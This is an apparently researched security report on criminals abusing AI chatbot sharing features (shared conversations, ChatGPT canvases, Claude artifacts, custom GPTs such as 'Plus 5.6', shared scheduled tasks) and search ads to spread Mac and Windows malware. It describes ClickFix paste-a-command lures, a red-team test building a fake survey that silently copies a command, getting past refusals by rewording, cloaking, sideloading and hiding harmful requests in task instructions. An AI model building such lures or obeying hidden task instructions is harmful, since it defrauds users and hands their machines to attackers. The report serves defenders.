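Criminals have advertised fake copies of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, through both shared conversations and ordinary fake pages. The best-documented case used an ordinary fake page. *When Trust Becomes the Payload in a Fake Codex ClickFix Campaign* (Osmani and Waizel, 2026), by two researchers at the network-security company Cato Networks, describes sponsored Google results that led Mac users to a fake download page and a command to run in Terminal. Huntress later listed the case as a variant of the December attack it had reported, but the guide was on Google Sites, Google's free website builder, and not in a shared ChatGPT conversation.

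The Google Sites page contained a frame that loaded the instructions from a server the attackers controlled, so they could replace the instructions without changing the page that Google hosted. They could also choose who saw the instructions. Visitors who were not using a Mac got harmless content, and one of the servers also showed it to anyone who tried the address with "codex" spelled correctly.

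A shared conversation can't do this by itself, because the provider serves the same text to everyone, including researchers. That may be one reason attackers move the command off the provider's domain, as they did in the campaign with the imitation GitHub page.

Osmani and Waizel found that earlier reporting had tied one of the domains in the campaign they studied to a Codex lure that used shared ChatGPT content. PhishFort's *How a Real ChatGPT Link Delivers Phishing via a Fake Codex Install* describes a case of that type, in which a Google ad led to a real chatgpt.com conversation with a command to paste. It is unclear whether the same people were responsible for both. PhishFort, an anti-phishing company, identified the malware in its case as MacSync, whereas Osmani and Waizel found strong similarities with the way criminals deliver AMOS.

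Attackers continued to use fake pages afterwards. In November 2026 Cato Networks reported more ads for fake versions of Codex, Claude Code and the Mac software installer Homebrew that led to imitation installer pages, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake Claude Code and Homebrew Ads Hand Mac Developers a Malware Command* (2026).

### What a conversation adds to a fake help page

A fake help page works only if readers believe its author knows about Macs. In a shared conversation, the chatbot seems to be the author. Maharaj describes this as an AI assistant appearing to guide the user through an installation. The question at the top may also closely match what the reader typed into Google, which makes the answer feel meant for them.

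The format also makes the command look normal. Chatbots regularly answer technical questions with a code block, a copy button and a sentence about what the code does. The malicious page described by The Eclectic Light Company let readers copy the command with one click and explained what it supposedly did. An instruction to open Terminal would stand out more on most other websites.

There are practical savings too. The attacker doesn't have to design a page or register a domain, because the provider supplies both.

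But a shared conversation requires the reader to see the command and agree to run it, which a designed page can avoid. Maharaj considers this requirement the most obvious red flag in the shared-chat attacks. He thinks a fake service notice with a download button is more worrying because nothing in it looks like an attack. If he is right, criminals may come to prefer rendered pages, at least for victims who would hesitate to open Terminal.

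Fake AI sites and software also seem to be far more common than malicious shared chats. Sophos reviewed its customers' security incidents for the year to the end of June 2026 and found 34 that really involved AI, nearly all of which came from such fakes. The sample is small, covers one company's customers and doesn't measure how often each kind of lure succeeds, but it does show that attackers don't need a shared chat.

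No published study has isolated the effect of the conversational format. Kaspersky analyst Vladimir Gursky, quoted in the company's press release, credits the combination of a trusted domain, a well-formatted page and a single command. Huntress describes five layers of trust but doesn't separate their effects. Trend Micro's traffic figures can't isolate the format's effect either, because the attackers changed both the domain and the format when they moved to claude.ai.

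A proper test would show the same instructions to two comparable groups of readers, as a chat to one group and as a plain help article to the other, with both on the same domain. Researchers would then count how many people in each group tried to run a harmless stand-in for the command. Attackers may already have better numbers. In the Cato Networks case, the script reported to the attackers' server as soon as a victim ran the pasted command, before it downloaded the malware. Anyone who has those reports and knows how many people clicked the ad can calculate what share of them ran the command, and can compare one lure with another.

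## Web pages built inside the chatbot

The author of a rendered page controls its layout, colors, buttons and wording, so a criminal can replace the chat format with a copy of a page visitors expect from the provider, such as a login screen, an outage notice or the download page for a desktop app. The copy appears on chatgpt.com or claude.ai, where people would look for the original.

A rendered page also runs code, so it may be able to collect what the reader types, open another site when the reader presses a button, or put text on the clipboard without the reader selecting anything. What it can do depends on the limits each provider sets. The provider usually adds a note or a few buttons above the page, and the attacker designs the rest.

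### Eye Security's experiment

The security company Eye Security tested these pages in January 2026, before it knew of any criminal using them. According to *From Helper to Adversary* (Tas, 2026), Huntress's report on the December disk-space lure prompted the team to ask which AI services let users publish content, and whether people send each other links to it. The team found that people often do. Some of the links led to staff surveys built as canvases, so an office worker might not find an unexpected canvas link odd.

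The team began with Gemini, which produced a clean, professional login screen from a one-line request. But anyone who opened the shared link first had to click through an interstitial, a warning screen saying that another person had made the app and that they should be careful with personal information. Tas suspects that most people would leave at that point, and the team gave up on Gemini.

The login screen ChatGPT generated looked clumsy and dated, so the team pasted Gemini's code into a ChatGPT canvas and shared that. This time the recipient got no warning screen. A small note at the top attributed the content to a user, but Tas thinks few people would notice or read it.

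The team then set the form to send visitors' input to a test address. When a visitor pressed the button, ChatGPT displayed a prompt to allow or refuse the page's network connection, with advice to refuse if they didn't recognize the app. Visitors could still have clicked Allow, but Tas expected most not to, and the team dropped the idea of stealing passwords this way.

The next version worked. The team disguised the canvas as a staff survey with an "I'm not a robot" box. When the visitor ticked the box, the page copied a command to the clipboard and displayed "verification" steps that had the visitor paste it into the Windows Run box, which starts whatever program a user names in it. The pasted text ended with a made-up verification number, which made it look like part of the check. This was a form of ClickFix that gave the visitor less to notice, because the page copied the command without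 the visitor selecting it.

ChatGPT's permission prompt covered connections made by the page, but the clipboard trick needed none, since the command would download the files after the visitor ran it. In the criminal cases that followed, no page is known to have collected passwords itself. The prompt may have discouraged that, or the criminals may have preferred malware that takes every password in the browser.

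According to Tas, Claude recognized the same attack as malicious and refused to add it to an artifact. Users can't freely edit an artifact's code and have to ask Claude for each change. Tas praised the refusal but thought that persistence and creative wording might get around it. About two weeks later, a malicious installation guide on claude.ai had about 10,000 views. Claude could still have been refusing the earlier attack, because code for a fake human check that secretly copies a command looks more suspicious than a page of installation steps.

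Eye Security reported the ChatGPT problem through OpenAI's bug bounty program, which rewards outsiders for finding security flaws. OpenAI replied that the report was out of scope because it concerned phishing, not a technical vulnerability. Excluding phishing is reasonable for a program that pays for software bugs, since writing to the clipboard is an ordinary browser feature. But a provider that does so still has to deal with the abuse by other means.

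The experiment shows what each service allowed in January 2026. The team didn't test the pages on users, so Tas's remarks about what people would notice or click are guesses, though sensible ones. The results may not apply to every ChatGPT page, because the criminals who copied the idea in May used a different sharing feature from the canvas link that Eye Security tested.

Eye Security also published a query that companies can run on their logs to find shared AI pages that staff opened from programs such as Outlook or WhatsApp. It looks for the page's address in the command that starts the browser. A click on a search ad happens inside a browser that is already running, so the query would probably miss most of the victims described below.

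### The Homebrew guide on claude.ai

In February 2026, people who searched Google for the Mac software installer Homebrew saw an ad for a page on claude.ai, an artifact with installation instructions, according to AdGuard's *Claude-linked Google ads dupe macOS users into installing malware*. AdGuard sells ad-blocking software, so it has a commercial interest in stories about bad ads, but it found and tracked the pages itself.

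The artifact was closer to a shared conversation than to a fake login screen, because it still relied on the reader pasting a command. That was enough, since the genuine way to install Homebrew is also a single Terminal command that downloads a script and runs it immediately. Familiarity helped people reject bad advice in the study by Lit and colleagues, but it may have had the opposite effect here, because anyone who had installed Homebrew before would expect a command like this. A careful reader could still have noticed that the real command contains a readable GitHub address, whereas the attackers had disguised theirs in Base64.

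Homebrew's users tend to be developers and engineers, so the campaign's victims may have had keys to code repositories and company servers on their laptops. AdGuard warns that a thief could use such keys to slip malicious code into software that other people install, but it gives no example of this from the campaign.

Published view counts for the campaign differ, and most of the difference probably comes from when somebody looked:

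| Who counted | What the number covers | Views |
|---|---|---|
| AdGuard, February 11 | One artifact, when AdGuard began tracking it | about 10,000 |
| Moonlock | One artifact, at an unstated time | over 15,600 |
| AdGuard, at removal | The artifact it had reported | about 21,000 |
| AdGuard, at publication | A second artifact, still online | about 4,300 |

Moonlock's figure comes from Hackread's *Google Ads and Claude AI Abused to Spread MacSync Malware via ClickFix*. It falls between AdGuard's two readings, so the two companies were most likely reading the same page's view counter as it rose. Both describe a Claude artifact that Google ads promoted to people searching for Homebrew. But neither company says they were looking at the same page, and AdGuard knew of several such pages. If Moonlock was looking at a different one, the two artifacts had about 41,000 views together, not 25,000.

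The 15,600 figure changed meaning as others repeated it. Anvilogic's *MacSync Infostealer via ClickFix & Claude Artifact Abuse* (2026) credits Moonlock with finding more than 15,600 "exposed users across two parallel variants". In Hackread's account, the 15,600 are views of the Claude page alone, which excludes the other variant, a Medium article that posed as Apple's support team. A page view count can include repeat visits and visits by researchers, and it doesn't show how many people ran the command.

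Anthropic removed the page 16 hours after AdGuard reported it. AdGuard says it reported the page immediately after discovering it, so if the count of 10,000 views was taken at about that time, roughly half of all the views came during those 16 hours. By February 13 AdGuard had seen the same kind of guide on Evernote, a note-taking service that also lets users publish pages.

### The fake outage on chatgpt.com

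The next known case, which Push Security calls LLMShare, did not use a pasted command. In May 2026, people who searched Google for "chatgpt", "chatgpt free" or a misspelling of the name could see an ad for a page on chatgpt.com. Maharaj found that ChatGPT rendered the page from custom code. The page showed a notice claiming that high traffic had made the website temporarily unavailable and offering the desktop app as a way to continue.

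Like the fake Atlas guide, this lure benefited from being on OpenAI's own domain, where a notice that ChatGPT is down makes the most sense. The supposed outage also explains why a person who came to chat sees no chatbot.

Two buttons at the top, "Show code" and "Remix with ChatGPT", showed that the page had been built in ChatGPT. Pressing the first would have shown the code that produced the notice. But neither button was a warning, and someone who had never built a page in ChatGPT had no reason to know what they implied.

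The download button led to a close copy of OpenAI's download page on the attacker's own domain, with buttons for Mac and Windows, a link to a Chrome extension and a section on mobile apps. Because visitors had just come from the real chatgpt.com, few would have seen a reason to stop.

It is less clear what the download did. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse Shared Content for ChatGPT Phishing Campaign* reported a suspected but unconfirmed infostealer. Azerbaijan's government computer emergency team, in *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected* (2026), reported that the Windows version checked whether it was running on a real user's computer or in a virtual analysis environment. Push did not publish the number of visitors or infections, so the campaign's size is unknown.

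According to ThreatCluster's *Malicious Use of ChatGPT Links to Distribute NetSupport RAT* (2026), criminals used the same excuse in September. A shared ChatGPT link with a false message about high traffic led Windows users into a ClickFix chain that installed NetSupport, a remote-access tool. This is weak evidence because ThreatCluster summarizes other sites' stories. It is also unclear whether the message was a fully designed page or ordinary text. If the account is right, these attackers kept the outage story but went back to asking users to paste a command, even though a download button had replaced that step in LLMShare.

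### FakeAgent

The FakeAgent campaign is the best-documented case of a rendered page leading to infections. On July 21 and 22, 2026, Huntress analysts noticed unusual installations of a program named ClaudeDesktop.exe at 29 organizations. Huntress published its report, *Inside FakeAgent*, on July 22, and the security company Securonix has summarized it in detail.

The victims had searched Bing for the Claude desktop app. Several of the sponsored results led to ordinary fake sites, but one led to the real claude.ai. It opened an artifact that imitated the app's download page, marked only by Anthropic's standard notice that the content came from a user. Huntress notes that Anthropic doesn't vet artifacts beyond adding that notice.

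The Download button sent the visitor to an address that began with `claude.ai` but was on a domain the attacker had registered. Addresses of this kind misled most participants in the study by Albakry and colleagues. A second attacker domain then delivered the file.

The file was a renamed copy of a genuine, signed program from the software company JetBrains. Windows programs load some of their code from separate files called libraries, and this one loaded a library from its own folder. The attackers had put an altered library there, so the trusted program ran their code, a technique called DLL sideloading. Securonix therefore advises defenders to examine the altered library and not to treat the JetBrains program itself as malicious.

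The final payload was SectopRAT, a remote access trojan that steals saved passwords, payment card details and files. Huntress also saw the attackers add exceptions to Microsoft Defender and create a scheduled task to reinstall the malware if somebody removed it.

Huntress reports that the artifact's counter showed about 7,100 views when Anthropic removed it, no later than July 22, and that Huntress itself saw the infection at 29 organizations. Dividing one figure by the other would not give a success rate, because most visitors were presumably not Huntress customers and one organization can have several infected computers.

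Some of the 29 organizations may never have seen the artifact. Securonix's summary connects them by the name of the program. Huntress continued to see infections from the second attacker domain through August, after the artifact was gone, so there must have been at least one other route to the file. CyberProof, another security company, later matched activity on computers it monitors to the same campaign. The number of affected organizations is therefore probably higher than 29, but the share that came through claude.ai is unknown.

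IT Security Guru's *FakeAgent Campaign* (2026) reports that Huntress traced the email address behind one of the domains to at least ten others, registered since December 2025. Huntress also linked the operator to a fake installer for Docker Desktop, a program for developers, that appeared on Docker's own public software library in April. Like the February attackers, who moved to Evernote, this operator seems to use whichever trusted site is convenient.

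### Cloaking

Attackers' own sites often use cloaking, which means serving harmless content to scanners and researchers while showing the lure to victims at the same web address. When a browser requests a page, the server receives the visitor's IP address, which often reveals whether the request came from a home connection or a data center. The server also receives the browser and operating system the visitor claims to use, and often the page they came from. These details help distinguish a scanner in a data center that opens the address directly from a person who has just clicked an ad.

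Some sites run code in the visitor's browser that collects details such as screen size and graphics hardware, a method known as browser fingerprinting. *ClickFix Domains Hide macOS Malware With Fingerprinting* (Jungco, 2026) describes a campaign that used this method on more than 250 domains to hide lures for Mac malware from scanners.

In the LLMShare case, Maharaj ran the address of the fake download page through URLScan, a service that opens a page and records what appears. URLScan instead got the website of a company that supposedly made virtual-reality products. ThreatRoundup reports that in November Cato Networks found similar switching in the chain of redirects behind the fake Claude Code and Homebrew ads.

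Cloaking weakens several defenses. A provider that automatically followed the links out of its published pages might have received the same harmless company site as URLScan and approved the fake outage notice. An employee who reports a suspicious page may be told that it looks fine. An investigator has to reach the page as a victim would, from an ordinary connection and preferably through the ad, and even then the ad may not appear.

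The rendered page is harder to cloak because the provider's server delivers it, as with a shared conversation. However, its code runs in the reader's browser, so in principle it could examine the browser and change what it displays. Neither Push nor Huntress reports this happening. The provider would still hold the code and could find any such behavior there, which is a reason to inspect the code as well as the page's appearance.

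Malware makes similar checks after it arrives. One of the libraries in FakeAgent checked the graphics hardware for signs of a virtual machine, such as less than one gigabyte of graphics memory, and timed a small calculation to see whether it finished implausibly fast. If the checks failed, the library didn't run, so a company that tests downloads in a virtual machine could have seen nothing wrong with it.

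### Where the malware came from

In both LLMShare and FakeAgent, the malware came from a domain that the attacker had registered. The page on the provider's domain contained a button but no malware. A company can block the attacker's domain without blocking ChatGPT or Claude, even if its filter checks only host names.

FakeAgent shows why such a block is useful. Anthropic's removal of the artifact cut off one route to infection, but stopping the August infections from the second attacker domain required another measure, such as blocking that domain. In the February attack, according to Hackread, the commands in the Claude artifact and the Medium article connected to the same server. Blocking that server would have stopped both, even if the pages had stayed online.

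The organizations infected in August had still not blocked the domain weeks after Huntress first described the campaign. A blocklist can include a domain only after somebody identifies it as malicious. Filters that block newly registered domains can help before then, but only while a domain counts as new. The attacker registered the first FakeAgent domain on May 9, more than ten weeks before the campaign began, so a filter that blocked domains only during their first month would have let it through.

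The first blockable address can appear late in an attack. In *Trusted Hops, Integer Hosts*, Johnson (2026) describes an infection investigated at Black Hills Information Security and reconstructed from the computer's DNS lookups, the requests that turn a website's name into a numeric address. The user clicked a search ad, and three seconds later the computer contacted chatgpt.com. Nearly two minutes after the click it went to Google Sites, and from there to a domain the attacker owned, which supplied the lure. That domain was the first blockable address, because every earlier name in the chain belonged to Google or OpenAI. The lookups contain only host names, so Johnson couldn't tell whether the ChatGPT page was a custom GPT, a shared conversation or an unrelated open tab.

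Blocking that one domain would have kept the lure off the screen. Without the block, the last step was harder to catch. The command that the user pasted gave the attacker's server address as a single long number, which Windows accepts in place of the usual four numbers separated by dots. Because the command used no domain name, a blocklist of domain names could not have stopped the download, and software that searches commands for ordinary-looking addresses could have missed it. A firewall rule against the server's numeric address would still have worked, because both formats lead to the same machine. The downloaded program was again a genuine signed one with an altered library, and on October 8 none of the 71 antivirus engines on VirusTotal flagged that library.

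## Custom assistants and the record of app stores

Shared conversations and rendered pages show content the attacker prepared earlier, while a custom assistant uses the provider's own model to respond to whatever the reader types. A custom GPT opens in the same kind of chat window as ChatGPT itself. Visitors normally see the name and icon the builder chose, but not the builder's instructions.

Impersonating OpenAI with a custom GPT takes little work. The FakeAgent attackers had to make a convincing copy of a download page, but the builder of a GPT gets OpenAI's real design and only needs a name that OpenAI might have used. Visitors also have to sign in before they can chat, so a fake assistant responds inside their own account, usually with their earlier chats listed beside it.

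Being listed in the provider's catalogue can add to people's trust in a custom assistant. People who find one in the GPT Store, which OpenAI opened in January 2024, may assume that OpenAI has checked it. *GPT in Sheep's Clothing*, a paper from the same month, warned that attackers could easily build malicious GPTs and that people should be careful even inside an official OpenAI product.

### The "Plus 5.6" case

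In late September 2026, people who searched Google for "chatgpt" could see a sponsored link to a custom GPT named "Plus 5.6". Plus is one of OpenAI's paid plans, and 5.6 looks like a version number. According to *Real ChatGPT pages are being abused to deliver malware* (Keverenge, 2026), the attackers chose the name to sound like an official OpenAI model. Huntress discovered the campaign, and nearly everything in the press coverage comes from its investigation.

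The link led to a real page on chatgpt.com, where the GPT gave essentially the same answer to whatever a visitor typed. *Attackers Combine ChatGPT Feature Abuse With ClickFix to Deliver RAT* (Palmer, 2026) describes the answer as a "Service Availability Notice" claiming that the model had limited availability on the "primary domain" and offering a link to a "backup domain".

The attackers probably needed only a few lines of instructions. A GPT's instructions reach the model together with the visitor's message, so the builder can tell the model to give the same reply to every question. The feature worked as OpenAI designed it. A visitor might have wondered why an unavailable service could answer, but the notice described a problem with only one domain, and regular ChatGPT users have seen the service fail before.

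The link opened a page on Google Sites that imitated the "verify you are human" check Cloudflare runs on many websites. The page told visitors to copy a command and paste it into Windows. The command led to a Windows installer package, which installed a genuine program signed by Canon along with the attackers' own code for that program to load. The FakeAgent attackers had used the same sideloading technique with a JetBrains program. In a later wave, the attackers switched from Canon's program to one from Stardock, a Windows software company, according to *Malicious Custom GPT on chatgpt.com lures users into installing a RAT* (Zorz, 2026).

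The final payload was a remote access trojan that let the attackers view the screen, search files, record from the webcam and microphone, and install more malware.

Huntress, as Palmer quotes it, pointed out that every step borrowed a trusted brand, including ChatGPT, Google, Cloudflare and Canon. The ChatGPT page, the Google Sites page and the Canon program were genuine, and only the Cloudflare check was forged. That check appeared on a page with a Google address, and it was the only fake that a person trained to look for fakes could have found.

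### Forty incidents, two of them through a GPT

Zorz reports that Huntress responded to at least 40 incidents connected to the Google Sites address and confirmed that two of them came through a custom GPT. Palmer refers more loosely to at least 40 infections related to the campaign, but an incident doesn't always end in an infection.

The two confirmed cases are a minimum, because investigators can't always reconstruct how someone reached a page. The other 38 victims may also have come through the GPT, or through an ad or link straight to Google Sites, so this evidence doesn't support attributing all 40 to custom GPTs.

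The infection that Johnson reconstructed from DNS lookups may belong to the same family, since it also went from a search ad to chatgpt.com and then to Google Sites. The gap of nearly two minutes before Google Sites is consistent with someone signing in, typing a question and reading the reply, but also with someone slowly reading a shared conversation.

OpenAI had removed the first GPT by September 25, after Huntress reported it. Two days later Huntress found a second one linked to the same campaign. Zorz checked the second GPT for an article published on September 29 and found it still online, though it no longer pointed to the malicious page. Whoever controls a GPT can edit it at any time, so the link could be restored, and Huntress believed that the attackers were already preparing a new installer.

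OpenAI's rule against new GPTs from personal accounts should make such replacements harder. It is unclear how the attackers got their second GPT. They may have built it before the rule took effect, used a business account, or taken over an existing GPT and renamed it. The rule would not prevent the last method, since existing GPTs still work.

Palmer quotes Huntress's advice that no legitimate website will ask people to paste a command to prove they are human. This is correct, and following it would have been enough to stop this attack. Zorz passes on the advice that no legitimate website will ever ask people to paste something into Terminal or PowerShell, which is too broad because Homebrew's genuine installation page does.

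### How common harmful assistants are

Researchers have tried to measure abuse of custom assistants since 2024. In the largest effort, *GPTracker* (Shen, Shen et al., 2025) continuously collected GPTs from the official store and held conversations with them automatically, gathering 755,297 GPTs and 28,464 conversation flows over eight months. After a language model scored the results and people reviewed them, the team identified 2,051 misused GPTs.

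That is about 0.3% of the GPTs collected, but the true rate could be higher, because the team recorded far fewer conversations than it collected GPTs. Misuse can also include helping a willing visitor do something OpenAI forbids, which is a different problem from deceiving the visitor. The figure therefore gives little indication of how many assistants resembled "Plus 5.6".

In *LLM App Squatting and Cloning*, Xie, Hou and colleagues (2024) looked for two kinds of impersonation that had long troubled mobile app stores. Squatting is giving an app a name that people could mistake for a popular app's name, and cloning is copying what another app does. Their tool, LLMappCrazy, used 14 techniques to generate variations on the names of the 1,000 top apps.

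The tool combined two measures to find clones. The first, Levenshtein distance, is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. For example, "Canva" and "Camva" have a distance of one. This measure catches close copies but misses paraphrases, so the team added a language model, BERT, to compare meanings.

Across six platforms, including the GPT Store, the team counted 3,509 squatting apps and 9,575 cases of cloning. In the samples it examined, 18.7% of the squatting apps and 4.9% of the cloning cases showed malicious behavior. That behavior included phishing and malware distribution, but also fake content and aggressive advertising, which do much less damage. If the samples were representative, the six platforms would have had roughly 650 malicious squatting apps and 470 malicious clones. These totals don't show how many were on OpenAI's own domain.

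This method might well have missed "Plus 5.6", because the name imitates the provider rather than another builder's popular assistant. A provider could easily close that gap by adding its own plan and model names to the comparison list. The check would also flag some honest builders who mention a model in their assistant's name, but a person could review those cases.

The link in the "Plus 5.6" notice is a weaker clue than the name, because many ordinary builders also send visitors to outside sites. *GPTs Window Shopping* (2024) surveyed 334,000 GPTs and looked more closely at builders who advertised theirs on EpicGPTstore, a separate listing site. A substantial share of those builders were trying to send visitors to blogs or paid services elsewhere. A provider that treated every outgoing link as suspicious would mostly flag ordinary marketing.

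Outsiders cannot easily test assistants at scale. *Do No Harm?* (2026) found 6,233 medical GPTs. OpenAI limited the researchers to about 100 prompts every three hours, so testing every GPT would have taken more than a year. They chose 1,500 instead, taking the 1,000 with the most conversations, 250 from the middle of the range and 250 from the bottom.

This is a sensible way to study what most patients encounter, but it would be a poor way to find a GPT like "Plus 5.6", which starts with no conversations, gets its visitors from an ad and may be gone within days. OpenAI is better placed to find one, because it can read the instructions behind every GPT without sending a prompt and can see when visitors to a new one suddenly start to arrive from search ads.

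Some GPTs can also send data to outside services through connections that OpenAI calls Actions. *An In Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystem* (2025) compared the data that Actions collected with their privacy policies and found that only 5.8% of Actions clearly disclosed their practices. Poor disclosure doesn't prove that an Action steals data, but a visitor who reads the policy before typing something private will usually learn too little to spot a malicious builder.

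### What a catalogue review covers

When OpenAI opened the GPT Store, it asked builders to verify a name or a website, and it set up a review process that used both software and human reviewers. Verifying a website proves only that the builder controls the domain, and a criminal can register and verify one. Shen and colleagues found their 2,051 misused GPTs in the official store, so the review had either approved them or not yet caught them.

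A review of the catalogue also misses assistants shared only by link, since a builder can give people a GPT's address without listing it. The news reports on "Plus 5.6" don't mention whether it was listed. The attackers needed only its address on chatgpt.com, not a listing, because the Google ad supplied the visitors.

A review at the moment of sharing would cover both routes. *GPT in Sheep's Clothing* found simple techniques very effective at detecting malicious GPTs, and in this case one test message would have produced the notice and its link. Attackers could make such tests less reliable, for instance by building an assistant that behaves normally most of the time, but they would have to describe the trick in the assistant's instructions, which OpenAI has.

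The reviewer would still need to recognize the link as harmful. "Plus 5.6" linked to a page containing the harmful command on Google Sites, a widely used legitimate service. An automated check that looked only at the domain would trust that page, the same mistake that let the GPT's own address through.

### What happened in app and extension stores

App stores and browser-extension stores have dealt with malicious publishers for much longer. Their experience shows above all that approval is a poor predictor of what an app will do later. In January 2020 Google described a family of Android malware called Bread, also known as Joker, and said it had removed about 1,700 of the family's apps from the Play store before anyone downloaded them. Some Bread apps started out clean to attract users and build the developer account's reputation, and received the harmful code in a later update.

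Control of a trusted product can also change hands. The Great Suspender, a Chrome extension that saved memory by putting idle tabs to sleep, had more than two million users when its developer sold it in 2020. In February 2021, Google removed it from the Chrome Web Store and disabled it in users' browsers because it contained malware.

In December 2024 an attacker tricked an employee of the security company Cyberhaven into granting access to the company's Chrome Web Store account. The attacker then used this verified account to publish a harmful version of Cyberhaven's extension, which had about 400,000 users. The new version passed Google's review, and browsers that already had the extension could install it automatically.

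These cases apply fairly directly to custom assistants. Builders can edit a published GPT, so they can add a malicious link after it passes review. The second "Plus 5.6" GPT changed in the opposite way when it stopped pointing to the lure. A provider that reviews assistants only when they are first published will miss both kinds of change. To catch them, it would have to check every edit to the name, instructions or links.

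Rules on developer identity carry over less well to custom assistants. Apple and Google charge developers a fee and ask who they are before letting them publish, which makes it harder to come back after a ban. The "Plus 5.6" attackers were back within two days, and similar requirements would probably have slowed them. But attackers using stolen accounts would avoid the requirements, while honest people would have to meet them every time. App developers have usually spent weeks on their app and can put up with a form and a short wait, but a teacher who makes a GPT in ten minutes for one class might not bother.

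A provider could reserve the stricter treatment for assistants that reach strangers. It might let anyone share a GPT with a few people, but ask for a verified identity and a review once the number of visitors passes a threshold. The threshold would have to be low, because a campaign that pays for every visitor can profit from a few dozen, and the 40 incidents Huntress handled would be hard to notice among ChatGPT's users.

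App stores depend heavily on scanning code, which is of little use for custom assistants because a GPT like "Plus 5.6" contains a sentence and a link but no malicious code. However, a provider can remove an assistant more completely than a store can remove an app. Apps and extensions leave copies on people's devices, which is why Google had to disable The Great Suspender in users' browsers. Users don't install GPTs, so they can't open one after OpenAI deletes it.

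*GPT in Sheep's Clothing* also suggests involving the community in keeping malicious builders out, as the Android store does. User reports help most when a product stays up long enough for someone to complain. Fake assistants that last hours or days leave little time for this, and a victim who believes the outage notice has no reason to report anything.

OpenAI's plan to replace custom GPTs with plugins will not settle these questions, because plugins would need the same checks.

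### Shared scheduled tasks

ChatGPT can also run scheduled tasks, such as summarizing the news every morning, and users can share these tasks by link. Anyone who opens the link can add a copy of the task to their own account. A shared task goes further than a custom assistant because the copy runs later, when its owner may not be watching, using the owner's account and the permissions of their connected apps.

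OpenAI says that the link includes the task's title, full instructions, schedule and original time zone, but not the creator's profile name, files, connected-app data or credentials. The recipient has to sign in before scheduling the task. For tasks that start in response to an event instead of at a set time, the recipient also needs their own connected app.

This danger is an inference from how the feature works. A criminal could publish a task that looks useful and hide a harmful request in long instructions that few people would read to the end. If the recipient had connected their email, the request might involve their messages. Success would depend on whether ChatGPT refused the request or asked the recipient before sending anything.

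A simpler misuse would need no connected app. A task could produce a message like the "Plus 5.6" notice, with a link, on a day the criminal chose. The recipient would get it from ChatGPT in their own account, possibly weeks after opening the original link and with no stranger's page open, and many people would find that more convincing than an ad.

If the creator later updates the shared task, the page at the link changes, but copies that people have already scheduled stay as they were. A creator therefore can't attract users with a harmless task and then turn their copies malicious, the way the Bread developers did with their apps.

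The same independence makes cleanup harder. Deleting the shared link stops new people from opening it but leaves existing copies running. If a malicious task spread, OpenAI would have to find and stop the copies in each recipient's account, much as Google had to disable an extension in each user's browser. OpenAI presumably could do this, since the tasks run on its servers, but it doesn't mention such a step in its description of link deletion.

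Readers can tell little from the address. Links to shared tasks begin with `chatgpt.com/s/`, so someone who has learned that `/share/` marks a stranger's conversation would also need to know this second form.

Workspace accounts have more protection than personal ones. Members of a Business or Enterprise workspace can view a public task from a personal account but can't schedule it in the workspace. On Enterprise and Edu plans, administrators can also turn off sharing of chats and tasks, and event-triggered tasks stay off until an administrator allows them. Personal accounts have no such barrier, so whoever opens the link decides whether to schedule the task. The best precaution is to read all the instructions first.

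## How search ads and search indexing bring victims

In nearly all the cases described so far, the victim reached the shared page through a search engine. The page can appear there because somebody paid for an ad that points to it, or because the search engine's crawler, the program that collects pages for its index, found a link to it and added it to the ordinary results.

Reports on these attacks often confuse search ads with search indexing, though the two need different remedies. A provider can prevent most indexing by putting an instruction to search engines on its own pages. It has much less control over ads, which criminals buy from the search company.

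### How an ad gets its address

An advertiser on Google enters a final URL, the address where a click should lead. The ad shows readers a display URL, which must have the same domain as the final URL, according to Google's *About the different types of URLs*. An advertiser therefore can't show `chatgpt.com` in an ad and send people to a look-alike site.

Google builds the address displayed in an ad from the domain of the ad's final URL. The advertiser can add pieces of text after it, of up to 15 characters each, which don't have to match the real address, according to Google's *Path*. Suppose a criminal buys an ad for a conversation at the made-up address `chatgpt.com/share/abc` and fills in "atlas" and "download". The ad could then show `chatgpt.com/atlas/download`, a page that may not exist. The reader would not see `/share/`, the only sign in the address that a user published the page,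 until after clicking. It is unclear whether any attacker has done this, and attackers have little need to because the domain alone is convincing.

Google's matching rule works well when one owner publishes everything on a domain, but on chatgpt.com it guarantees that a criminal's ad displays OpenAI's domain.

Google's *Destination requirements* allows Google to reject an ad for a site on a domain that hosts many people's sites if the site doesn't have its own subdomain. On GitLab Pages, every site has its own name in front of `gitlab.io`, so a reader can see that the page is not on the company's main site. Shared conversations don't have their own subdomains. A strict reading of the rule might exclude all ads for them, but Google evidently didn't apply it that way.

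Google also forbids ads for pages designed solely to send people elsewhere, a description that fits the fake outage notice on chatgpt.com. Google's ban on redirects to another domain did not stop that notice, presumably because the visitor had to press a button. According to SEO Day's *Google Ads*, Google has been able to approve exceptions to the redirect ban since July 2026, but the attacks described here didn't need one.

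Malwarebytes advises readers to open the three-dot menu beside an ad, which leads to the advertiser's verified name and location. This check can fail because criminals also take over other people's ad accounts, as Maharaj mentions, so the name may belong to a genuine business. Even so, an unrelated company's name on an ad for ChatGPT is a good reason not to click.

Advertisers can choose which searches, places and times an ad appears for. The ads for the fake outage notice also reached people who typed "chatgo" or "cvhatgpt". Maharaj's team found the ads hard to reproduce, probably because the attackers had limited where or when they ran. Trend Micro couldn't directly reproduce the sponsored results in the campaign it studied either. Such limits make reports harder to confirm, since an employee at Google or OpenAI who repeats the search from another country may see nothing wrong.

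### Shared chats in ordinary search results

OpenAI once let users who shared a ChatGPT conversation tick a box to make it discoverable through search engines. According to *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* (Morris, 2025), the magazine Fast Company found thousands of conversations on Google in the summer of 2025, some with details that could help identify the user. OpenAI at first called the option's label "sufficiently clear", but withdrew the option around the end of July.

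Goodwin's *ChatGPT kills Google-indexable chats over privacy fears* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the feature made it too easy to share things by accident. OpenAI also said it was working to remove the conversations from search engines. It removed the feature over privacy concerns, but this also took away an easy way for criminals to get malicious chats indexed by ticking the same box.

Claude conversations also appeared in Google search results that year. MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search* reports that Anthropic told Forbes this happened only because users had posted the links publicly, and that the company blocked search engines from crawling its site.

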